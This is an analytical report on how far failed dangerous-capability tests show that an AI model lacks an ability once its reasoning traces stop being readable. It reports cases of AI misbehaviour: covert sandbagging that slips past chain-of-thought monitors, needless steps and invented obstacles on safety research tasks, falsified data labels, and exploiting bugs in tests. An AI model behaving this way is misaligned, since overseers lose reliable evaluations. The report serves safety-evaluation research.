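# Standards of evidence for claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability when its reasoning cannot be read

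## Inability claims and what readable reasoning contributed to them

Before they release a new model, the companies that build the most capable AI systems test it for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. If the model does badly, the developer usually concludes that it lacks the ability. This conclusion is called an inability claim, meaning that the model cannot do a specified dangerous thing even if someone tries hard to make it. A model that refuses a request, or whose answers a filter blocks, may still have the ability to fulfil the request, so an inability claim is about what the model can do with its refusals and filters removed.

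In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) distinguish inability claims from control claims, that the model cannot cause the harm given the safeguards around it, and trustworthiness claims, that the model could cause the harm but consistently will not. They focused on inability because it offers the simplest and best understood argument, and because developers at the time largely relied on it, openly or tacitly.

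An inability claim fits naturally in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases developed in industries such as energy and transport after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists their parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. A safety case has to explain why a low score on a given test means little danger in the world, so test results alone are not enough.

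Which abilities need that explanation depends on the danger threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's internal rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, has two such levels. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and "Critical" if, among other things, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in September, applies both levels. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, so it could not claim inability there. In biology, it treated Astra as High but not Critical, a current inability claim, because the model scored below a provisional pass mark on all four tests the company now uses for Critical.

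Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Cases* that it is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. To show that a model has an ability, a developer need only get it to do the task. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training is called elicitation, and OpenAI concedes that its test results are only a lower bound on what more elicitation might reveal. A model may also fail because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

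Even open refusals can make a test result hard to interpret. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of practical biology knowledge, well below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Whether Astra falls below or above the expert baseline therefore depends on how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly.

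### The standard argument

Clymer and colleagues set out the usual form of an inability argument. Paraphrased, its premises run as follows.

1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has identified the strategies by which users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the dangerous work, such that a model unable to do the proxies could not carry out the strategies either.
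3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at those very tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at them.
5. The model will go on failing them for as long as it is in use, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and models whose part it plays.

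The failure after fine-tuning is the only test result on the list. The other items are reasons to care about that result, and each can be wrong independently of the others.

The argument needs proxy tasks that are necessary for the dangerous work. In one strategy that Clymer and colleagues consider, a model supports itself financially while copying itself across the internet. Their sample proxy task is opening an account on an online labour marketplace through a browser. A model that fails this task seems unlikely to be able to support itself online, but the failure is much weaker evidence if there is a way to earn money without such an account. Goemans and colleagues address this problem in their worked example for cyberattacks. They start by specifying an attacker, a method and a target, such as an amateur who uses the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. Hacking puzzles serve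 as proxies for the real attack, and the inability claim holds if the amateur, with the model's help, still falls short of the next tier of attacker. The developer needs separate evidence that the puzzles represent real attacks. Goemans and colleagues also ask developers to write down defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step in the case might be wrong.

The fine-tuning premises matter most, because they support the step from "the model failed" to "the model cannot". Clymer and colleagues prefer supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on records of people performing the task. They regard a failure after that as stronger evidence than a failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards successes but does little to make the model explore. Yet supervised training can also miss an ability. The examples may be too few or too similar, or the optimisation may go wrong. The model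 may be able to do the task in a way that the human demonstrations don't cover. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the conditions under which the method works were not well understood.

The remaining premises concern what could happen outside the test or after it. A model that learns in use may work out steps it did not know when it was tested, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. No red team will find the best scaffolding, the software that wraps tools and prompts around a model, so the team has to argue that better scaffolding would not have given the model the dangerous ability.

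Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as potentially strong, but expected them to stop working as models improved, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the abilities on the list. Astra's cybersecurity rating supports that prediction.

### What a trace let evaluators check

Evaluators came to rely on a model's reasoning for several of the six premises, although none of the premises mentions it. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought (CoT), is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from most of the leading laboratories, gives two reasons to think that this text reveals something about the computation behind it.

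Korbak and colleagues give two grounds for expecting a model's reasoning to appear in its text. The first is that some reasoning has to be written down. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information moves upward through a fixed stack of layers for each word or word-fragment the model produces. The model can bring a late result back to the bottom of the stack for further work only by writing it down, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The second is that models tend to think aloud even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues trust the first ground much more, since training could easily erode a habit. They think many of the worst harms would require the kind of planning that has to appear in the text, but they call this an open question and acknowledge that the written reasoning is at best an incomplete record.

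Even an incomplete record of a model's reasoning can help a lot in judging whether the model tried on a test it failed. OpenAI acknowledges that an evaluator who sees only a model's actions will struggle to tell a deliberate failure from an honest one. When METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it looked for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Its staff read 30 transcripts and ran an automated monitor over another 51. The monitor flagged seven, and on inspection all seven were false alarms. The same monitor had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it missed about one in five even when the evidence was there to read. METR called its evidence on this point weak, but it was direct evidence about effort, which a test score cannot provide.

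A trace also helps to show how close the model came to succeeding. A model may score zero because it had no idea where to begin, or because it had the right plan but got the last command wrong. In the second case, the model might succeed with a better prompt, which weakens any claim that the failure will last. Test designers can recover some of this information by giving partial credit. ExploitBench, one of the hacking tests in the Astra card, awards sixteen separate marks for progress towards a full break-in, while ExploitGym gives credit only for a full break-in. Without partial credit, the trace may be the only record of which step the model failed at, or of a correct approach that it considered and dropped.

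Readable reasoning can also show whether the model recognised the test. A model must suspect that it is being tested before it can deliberately underperform only on tests. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested Astra for deceptive behaviour, found that the model voiced this suspicion in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence in either direction. Apollo was testing conduct, but the same concern applies to tests of ability. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily identify a METR task as a test. A trace that mentions the test is good evidence that the model recognised it, but a trace without such a mention doesn't rule out recognition, because the model may have noticed the test and not written that down.

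Finally, the transcripts can show that the test was faulty. When METR examined failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found tasks that were ambiguous or that assumed tools the model did not have. Removing seven of them raised its estimate of the length of software task that the model completes half the time from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR noted that this correction is biased because it examined only failed runs. Cheating can distort the estimate far more. METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden shortcuts. The estimate is about 11 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

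The most instructive case is a protein-binding test that OpenAI had used for the Critical level in biology and retired with the Astra card. Each problem offered five candidate proteins, all designed to attach to the same spot on a target, but only one did. OpenAI did not tell the model how many would attach, so that it would have to rely on biochemistry rather than elimination. The indicative pass mark of 30% drew on a survey of 20 experts. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a setting on the test computer whose name included "single_true".

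Although a leak of this sort makes a test easier, and so seems to strengthen the evidence of inability when a model still fails, Astra scored lower than random guessing would be expected to. Astra got 0.0%, as did a version of it without the usual training to refuse, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random from each set would give the right answer about a fifth of the time. Astra may have named several proteins or none because it did not know that there was a single binder, and lost the mark each time, though that depends on how the test was marked. OpenAI's account of the retirement does not explain the zero. On its face, a zero is the strongest score for supporting an inability claim, but it is also the score that most needs a transcript to explain it.

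### How reasoning becomes unreadable

Several different things can take these checks away, and they do so to different extents.

A model may write little or no reasoning, which an evaluator can at least see. OpenAI found that Astra's traces are shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. This accounted for most of the drop in what a monitor could learn from them, and in several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

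In other cases, the reasoning text is available but compressed or unclear. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tested Astra before release, could generally follow its raw reasoning but found more phrases of uncertain meaning than before. AISI thought some of them would make sense with more context. METR had already found oddities such as "code illusions" in the traces of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Korbak and colleagues had warned of this drift, because training that rewards only the final answer does nothing in particular to keep a model's reasoning in ordinary English. Unclear text slows evaluators down and makes mistakes more likely, but it still contains much of the information.

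Latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and is never written as text, is a more serious problem. A long, fluent trace can then be irrelevant to how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues say that for tasks that do not require thinking aloud, a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety. The range of such tasks is growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that unwritten reasoning improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to its architecture. One such change is to pass information through the same layers repeatedly. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) cites a press report that Astra works this way.

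The last obstacle is that the model writes a readable trace but the evaluator does not get to see it. Developers often give outsiders a summary instead of the raw text, and on AISI's long simulated cyberattacks up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing. This obstacle is not technical, and a developer could remove it by giving evaluators the raw text.

Current frontier models still write reasoning traces. In June, METR (2026) reported that the most advanced models it had examined relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and that their architectures made long serial reasoning impossible without it. Astra, a later model, also seems unable to hide reasoning that it needs to write. When OpenAI had it work covertly on mathematics problems that required written reasoning, a monitor with a full view of the run always noticed. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill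 et al., 2026) found in AISI's pre-release testing that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Evaluators can expect to lose the trace first on dangerous tasks that take little reasoning, and last on long, difficult ones.

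## How much a failed test proves, with and without a readable trace

When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, an evaluator has some reason to think that it lacks the ability. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that reason is, as the number of times more probable a failure is if the model lacks the ability than if it has it. At a ratio of 1, a failure is equally probable either way, so the evaluator has learned nothing about whether the model has the ability.

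Evaluators multiply the ratio by the odds they held before the test. If they started at even odds that the model lacks the ability, a ratio of 10 moves them to 10 to 1. Their residual doubt, the probability that the model has the ability, is then 1 in 11, or about 9%. A ratio of 1,000 would reduce it to about 0.1%. If they had instead started out thinking the model nine times more likely to have the ability than to lack it, a ratio of 10 would leave them close to even odds, which is too uncertain to support a claim that the model lacks the ability.

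A model that lacks the ability will fail the test unless it guesses correctly by luck, so the ratio depends on how often a model that has the ability would also fail.

### Why more attempts stop helping

A capable model can fail a test by chance. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing ten times in a row, and less than a 0.1% chance of failing twenty times in a row.

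A capable model can also fail because of something that affects every attempt. It may be sandbagging. The evaluator may have worded the request badly, or the test computer may lack a tool that the task needs. Each of these is a shared cause of failure, and a model that fails the first attempt because of it will fail the hundredth for the same reason. Let s be the probability that a shared cause is at work, given that the model is capable. Then:

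P(n failures | capable) = s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ

The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by this quantity. More attempts shrink only the second term, so the ratio can never exceed 1/s.

If s = 0.1 and p = 0.3, ten failures give a ratio of 8, twenty give 9.9, and a million give 10. The value of s is an illustrative assumption, and readers can substitute their own. Without a shared cause, twenty failures would give a ratio of about 1,250.

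More attempts still help when p is small. An attacker may be content with a method that works one time in a hundred, and a model with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of failing a hundred attempts by luck. The ratio after those hundred failures is only 2.3. Raising it to 7 takes about 300 failed attempts, and by then the ceiling is again the main limit on the ratio.

Failing several different tests is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than failing one test repeatedly, because a missing tool or a badly worded prompt in one test may not recur in the next. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra falls short of Critical in biology is stronger for drawing on four different tests. But a model that was hiding its ability could hide it on all four, and any other evidence that the hiding would suppress has the same weakness.

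### What a trace monitor adds

A trace monitor, usually a second AI model that reads the first one's reasoning, can reduce the first term, which more attempts cannot. Suppose it catches a fraction d of the failures that come from a shared cause. If the model fails every attempt and the monitor flags nothing, the only shared failures left to consider are those the monitor missed, so the first term drops from s to s(1 − d) and the ceiling rises from 1/s to 1/(s(1 − d)).

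The table gives the likelihood ratio for s = 0.1 and p = 0.3, with a monitor that never raises a false alarm.

| Failures in a row | No trace | d = 0.11 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 38 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 11 | 580 |
| 50 | 10 | 11 | 1,000 |

Even an excellent monitor adds little evidence after five failures, because the model could still have failed through bad luck. After fifty failures, the same monitor strengthens the evidence by a factor of 100. A monitor that catches 11% of hidden failures adds almost nothing, however many times the model fails.

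False alarms lower these figures. If the monitor also flags a fraction f of honest failures, a model that lacks the ability goes unflagged less often, and the ceiling is multiplied by 1 − f. A monitor that flagged every transcript would have a perfect d but be useless. In practice, people can read the flagged transcripts and clear the innocent ones, as METR did. With d set to the 79% catch rate of METR's monitor and s still at 0.1, the ceiling is about 48.

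That calculation can overstate the ceiling because it assumes that d is the share of all shared failures the monitor catches, whereas a sandbagging monitor looks only for sandbagging. Suppose that half of s comes from sandbagging and half from a clumsy prompt that fails to bring the ability out. A monitor that catches 99% of the sandbagging still misses the other half, so the ceiling is about 20 instead of 1,000. A model that has misunderstood what the evaluator wants doesn't intend to fail, so its trace won't show any such intention. Evaluators have to address these failures by other means, such as further training on the task.

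### OpenAI's test of covert sandbagging

OpenAI has measured something close to d for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the Astra system card, it adapted the setup from *LLMs Can Covertly Sandbag on Capability Evaluations Against Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Li and Siegel, 2025).

The main test used 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a dataset that covers dangerous knowledge, and put each question to the model three times. The control version gave no further instruction, and a second version told the model to underperform. A third added that its reasoning was being monitored, and a fourth explicitly told it to avoid detection. OpenAI then ran a monitor that read only the trace and looked specifically for sandbagging, and scored it on the questions that the model answered correctly in the control version and wrongly when told to underperform. These wrong answers are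 as close as one can get to known cases of a model hiding what it knows.

Both models did as they were told. OpenAI reports that accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, a net loss of nearly one in five correct answers. This is milder than the total failure in the formula, but a developer whose pass mark was between the two scores would still draw the wrong conclusion. The 80% expert baseline on OpenAI's test of practical biology knowledge, for example, would lie between them.

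When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly 100% of Sol's sandbagged answers but less than 11% of Astra's. With s = 0.1 and "nearly 100%" taken as 99%, the formula gives a ceiling of about 1,000 for Sol and about 11 for Astra. Within one generation, the trace lost nearly all its value as evidence about a model that tries to hide.

The monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging under the same instruction on a second test, which used 50 software tasks from an internal benchmark called Monorepo-Bench. Sol can't be compared with Astra on this test because it did not underperform on these tasks even when OpenAI asked it to.

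OpenAI also tested the first layer of the monitoring system it runs on its models in ordinary use. This monitor saw the whole record of what the model did, with the sandbagging instruction removed. On the WMDP questions, it caught almost no sandbagging by either model, even when neither was trying to hide it. On the software tasks, it caught fewer than half of Astra's sandbagged attempts when Astra wasn't told to avoid detection, and 2.1% when it was. So even Sol's ratio of 1,000 depends on running a monitor built to detect sandbagging. If a general-purpose monitor flags nothing, that is very little evidence that the model tried.

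OpenAI draws the natural conclusion that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

This conclusion may be too strong for long tests if the monitor rarely flags honest answers, because the 11% is a rate per question and an evaluator looks at the whole test. A fall of 16 points on 400 questions is about 64 lost answers, of which the monitor might flag seven. If it never flagged honest answers, one flag would be enough to show that the model was sandbagging, and d for the whole test would be far above 0.11. But with a false-alarm rate of 5% per question, an honest model would get about 20 flags and a sandbagging one about 24, and an evaluator could not reliably tell them apart. Counting flags across the test also does not help where the monitor catches nothing, as on the software tasks, or where the test consists of a few long tasks instead of hundreds of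 short questions.

A model could also distort the measurement of d itself. OpenAI tested this on coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI asked Astra to make it harder to see in the trace, but no more than usual when OpenAI asked Astra to make it easier to see. This is mildly reassuring, since a model that wanted to inflate d would need to look more open than it normally is. However, the result doesn't rule out that a model could hide nothing in its traces while OpenAI measured them and start hiding things later.

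### Would a model do this unasked?

Astra hid its sandbagging because OpenAI instructed it to, so the experiment shows that it can do this, not that it is inclined to. In the formula, the result bears on d, the chance of catching a model that hides what it can do, but does not change s. OpenAI makes a similar point about its monitoring results in general, which come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

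The milder versions of the test support this reading. When the prompt mentioned the surveillance but did not ask Astra to avoid it, the monitor caught about as much sandbagging as when the prompt did not mention surveillance. The results were less reassuring in another experiment, in which OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack at first, but it caught substantially fewer once the prompt mentioned the monitor, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught them all. Seeing actions would help less with sandbagging, because a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is not incriminating in itself, as an attack is.

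The prompted tests may also make Astra look worse than it is where deliberate scheming is concerned. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative would first have to notice the test, see a reason to fail it and decide to do so, and some of that reasoning could appear in the trace. The instruction in OpenAI's experiment made those steps unnecessary, so the model had less to write down. This argument is weaker for a model that underperforms without any plan, and OpenAI has since found Astra doing something of that kind.

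OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was oddly bad at safety research. According to their November report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created. In most of these sessions, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

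IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account, describes how OpenAI checked the suspicion. OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like ordinary work on making AI more capable. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like capabilities work. Sol showed almost no difference. When OpenAI excluded open refusals, the gap was still 5 percentage points. Excluding the runs in which the trace revealed an intention to withhold help brought it to 4.7. The gap fell to 0.75 only when OpenAI removed every run whose trace contained even a passing ethical doubt.

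OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to conceal its abilities or influence decisions about its release. It thinks the simplest explanation is excessive caution, and an instruction to be careful did widen the gap by half. But it could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, seems to have moved toward OpenAI's view. In September, the AI publication Transformer quoted him as very worried that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked. By November, in remarks that thezvi quotes, he thought a simpler explanation was that Astra finds these tasks "sketchy" and does not want to refuse openly.

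A model that quietly holds back on work it finds distasteful gets the same low score as one that schemes, so the more innocent explanation does little to support a claim of inability. Questions about pathogens seem at least as likely to prompt this holding back as safety research. OpenAI counts open refusals as correct answers in its biology tests, but this doesn't account for answers that look sincere and are worse than the model could have given.

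Still, the effect OpenAI measured was partial. If a model's chance of success on each attempt fell from 16% to 10%, its chance of failing twenty times in a row would rise from 3% to 12%, and an evaluator could make up the difference with more attempts. The formula's s covers the worse case, in which the model holds back so consistently that no number of attempts will help. OpenAI's experiment does not show how often that happens, but it does show that a model can underperform for a reason common to many tasks, without being instructed to and usually without a visible decision, so an s close to zero would be hard to defend for Astra.

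### When the model knows it is a test

Apollo Research met the same difficulty when it tested Astra's conduct. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo discounted this apparent improvement, partly because it had only three days for testing and partly because Astra often wrote that it was being tested. Astra did this in 41% of samples, at a setting where the older GPT-5.5 did so in 28%.

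The likelihood ratio helps explain Apollo's reasoning. A well-behaved model would be expected to behave well in a test, but so would a badly behaved model that knows someone is watching. If the badly behaved model would nearly always recognise the test, good conduct is almost equally likely from either model, and the ratio is close to 1. Ten thousand clean runs do not change this, for the same reason that a million failures could not raise the ratio above 10.

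The 41% is not the value of s, however. If Astra recognised the test only in the runs where it said so, the remaining 59% would be fair trials, and good conduct in them would be strong evidence. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol in this way on simulated coding tasks based on its employees' past requests. Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6% of these runs and Sol in 2.8%. Over all the tasks, Astra's actions drew 53% fewer serious flags than Sol's. On the tasks where neither model voiced suspicion, the reduction was about 57%, so the suspicion Astra wrote down does not explain its better behaviour.

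Evaluators could sort attempts at a dangerous task in the same way and check whether the model does worse when it voices suspicion. They would have to interpret the result carefully, since a hard task can itself prompt suspicion. On a set of very difficult hacking tasks, much of what Astra wrote about the test concerned whether the task was impossible by design. Sorting also can't account for suspicion that doesn't appear in the trace.

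### The newer model

In November OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the new system card gives no reason to raise the estimate of d. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested and is better at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Neither finding includes a new recall figure for prompted sandbagging, so the calculation should still use the September figures, though they may overstate recall for the newer model.

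OpenAI again rated GPT-6.2 Astra High but not Critical in biology, which amounts to a claim that the model lacks Critical-level ability. It scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for High and only slightly higher on the tests for Critical. Among the outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two experts judged the model weak at thinking up threats. thezvi suspects that the model recognized the tests and was less inclined to do well on them, which would amount to sandbagging whether or not it was deliberate.

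That could be right, but the scores are poor evidence for it. Different tests measure different skills, and a model can improve at some and not at others. OpenAI had also changed when the model refuses high-risk requests. Mixed results are about as probable if the model has stopped improving in biology as if it is holding back, so they do little to support either explanation. A monitor with Sol's recall could have helped to tell the two apart. With Astra's recall, a monitor that flagged nothing would add almost no evidence.

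## How much a model can do without writing its reasoning down

A reasoning trace contains only the reasoning a model writes down. How much it omits depends on how much the model can work out before writing the next word. Researchers quantify this capacity either by making the model answer immediately or by counting the computation steps its architecture allows.

### The no-CoT time horizon

A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. To measure it, testers need problems for which they know roughly how long people take. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an analysis from September 2026, used 37 sets of such problems, ranging from arithmetic and crosswords to competition mathematics. The testers told Astra to give its final answer immediately, without planning or checking, and confirmed that it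 had produced no hidden reasoning text. In 31 of the sets, the answer was a single token (a word or part of a word), so Astra could not write out reasoning in the answer either.

The analysis then corrected the scores for lucky guesses, gave each set equal weight, and fitted a curve that relates success to the time t a person needs:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here h is the horizon, the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

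Before Astra's release, AISI measured the horizon on competition mathematics at 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, a nearly ninefold increase. OpenAI published the result in the Astra system card. AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate. If some of the problems were in Astra's training data, it could have recalled the answers instead of working them out. Contamination would explain the gap only if it helped Astra more than Sol, which could have happened if some problems appeared online between the two models' training runs. AISI also had little time for testing, which limited the depth of its analysis.

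The wider set of problems gives a similar answer, but only with an added assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, and scores that high don't show where its performance starts to fall. The curve fitted to only the real single-token results put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The analysts therefore added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour.

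A commenter asked what justified the assumed zeros, since the fitted curve did not predict them. The analysts replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail much longer ones. That is reasonable for a 96-hour problem but less obviously so for a 2-hour one. The estimate also depends on the number of imaginary sets. With one set instead of ten, the median is between 1.1 and 1.6 hours, depending on how long the set's problems are. If the analysts instead drop every set that Astra has mastered, they get 9 minutes. The upper end of the range therefore depends on assumed failures that no test has confirmed.

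The upper end also matters most for safety. With the imaginary failures included, k is about 0.55, and on that curve Astra would solve 80% of the tasks that take a person a minute and a half and 20% of the tasks that take nearly four hours. An 80% failure rate would not be enough for a developer who wanted to claim that Astra cannot do four-hour tasks without writing anything down.

Like any test of ability, a test in which the model can't write out its reasoning (a no-CoT test) gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. When the testers added a string of counting numbers to each mathematics problem, Astra's score rose from 77% to as much as 90%. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. On another set of problems, adding the numbers lowered the score. A model could also deliberately underperform on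 a no-CoT test.

### Serial depth and the dispute over Astra's architecture

A model's serial depth is the number of steps it can compute in sequence between written tokens. Korbak and colleagues explained that an ordinary transformer has limited serial depth because a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as text.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this into something a developer can calculate. It adapts a definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026), which takes the longest path through the computation that never passes through readable text. Each step on the path combines two numbers into one. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

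L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is their width and n is the length of the text the model is reading. The half-brackets mean rounding up. Width and length enter as logarithms because a computer can add a long list of numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

A hypothetical model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and about a million tokens of text has a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17), or 9,300. Doubling the text adds only 100 steps and doubling the width adds 400, but doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. This helps explain why models have grown enormously without becoming much deeper. Among open models that reason in text, Redwood found none with a depth above 17,000.

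A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, as Astra reportedly does. Looping makes it easier to add depth later, because a developer may be able to increase the number of loops without training a new model from scratch. A looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once.

The Information first reported Astra's design shortly before the model's release, and *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* collects the exchange that followed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that Pachocki had co-authored the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such changes.

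Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that it was consistent with Astra having a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could readily deploy Astra at a much greater depth, whether the model was an unusually large jump in unwritten reasoning, and whether the design would make it natural to add far more depth later.

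AISI's figure suggests a jump. The evidence on adding more loops is mixed. The deepest looped research model in the post's survey was trained with up to 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards, but the largest model used only two. More loops may not be a good use of computing power at that size.

Geoffrey Irving objected to the whole style of argument. Irving was guessing what OpenAI would say, not replying to Pachocki, but the objection is relevant to what Pachocki said. Irving had been asking experts in circuit complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies what computations of limited depth can do, and they had so far agreed that limiting the depth rules out very little unless the limit is very low. Irving called a limit in the hundreds, which the post takes to mean hundreds of layers, a "fake bound".

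Some rough arithmetic supports Irving. The post cites earlier experiments on open models in which the no-CoT time horizon doubled for every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. At that rate, a model twice as deep would have a horizon about six times as long, which is not far below the ninefold gap that AISI measured between Sol and Astra. The 1.3 figure is uncertain, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Still, Pachocki's statement could be entirely accurate even if there were a very large increase in what a model can do without writing its reasoning down.

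Depth is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's November study found that unwritten reasoning also improves as perplexity (a model's error in predicting text) falls. The first stage of training is meant to reduce perplexity, so unwritten reasoning would probably improve even if developers never changed their architectures. Redwood considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth contributing significantly to the decline in Astra's monitorability. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain why Astra has more control over what its traces contain, but that is a narrower claim.

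### Control over the trace

Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning trace. OpenAI measures it with more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with a rule for the trace, such as avoiding a keyword or writing only in lowercase. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. On AISI's test, Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%. The scores depend on the test, but Astra scored much higher than Sol on both.

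In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 controlled only 0.3% of its reasoning traces at a length of 10,000 characters. The accompanying study also found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. In Astra, however, controllability rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's November study confirmed that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, as can training on text that other models wrote.

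OpenAI is still investigating the cause in Astra's case. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the traces, and it found that the increase went along with the improvement in unwritten reasoning. The two could be connected because a model that needs its trace to reach the answer has to fill it with working, whatever its instructions. Once the model can reach the answer without the trace, it can write anything there.

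OpenAI treats a model's control over its reasoning trace as only a warning sign, since following a rule about capital letters is very different from deceiving a monitor. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in some of the November tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI and AISI both found that control weakens as traces get longer. It would therefore be harder for a model to fake a long, detailed, unsuccessful attempt at a problem than a short one, although the model doesn't have to make a long attempt.

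### Why a hard task should leave a trace

If there is a limit to how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down, it should be unable to do a sufficiently hard task in secret.

1. The dangerous task requires a longer chain of reasoning than the model can complete without writing.
2. To complete the chain, the model must therefore write some of its intermediate results down.
3. A monitor can recognise those results for what they are.
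4. So the model cannot carry out the task without the monitor noticing.

In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) attribute the second step to Emmons and colleagues (2025). Schulz (2025) proposed a similar safety case, in which a developer shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability when it doesn't write out its reasoning, and that monitoring would reveal the ability when it does.

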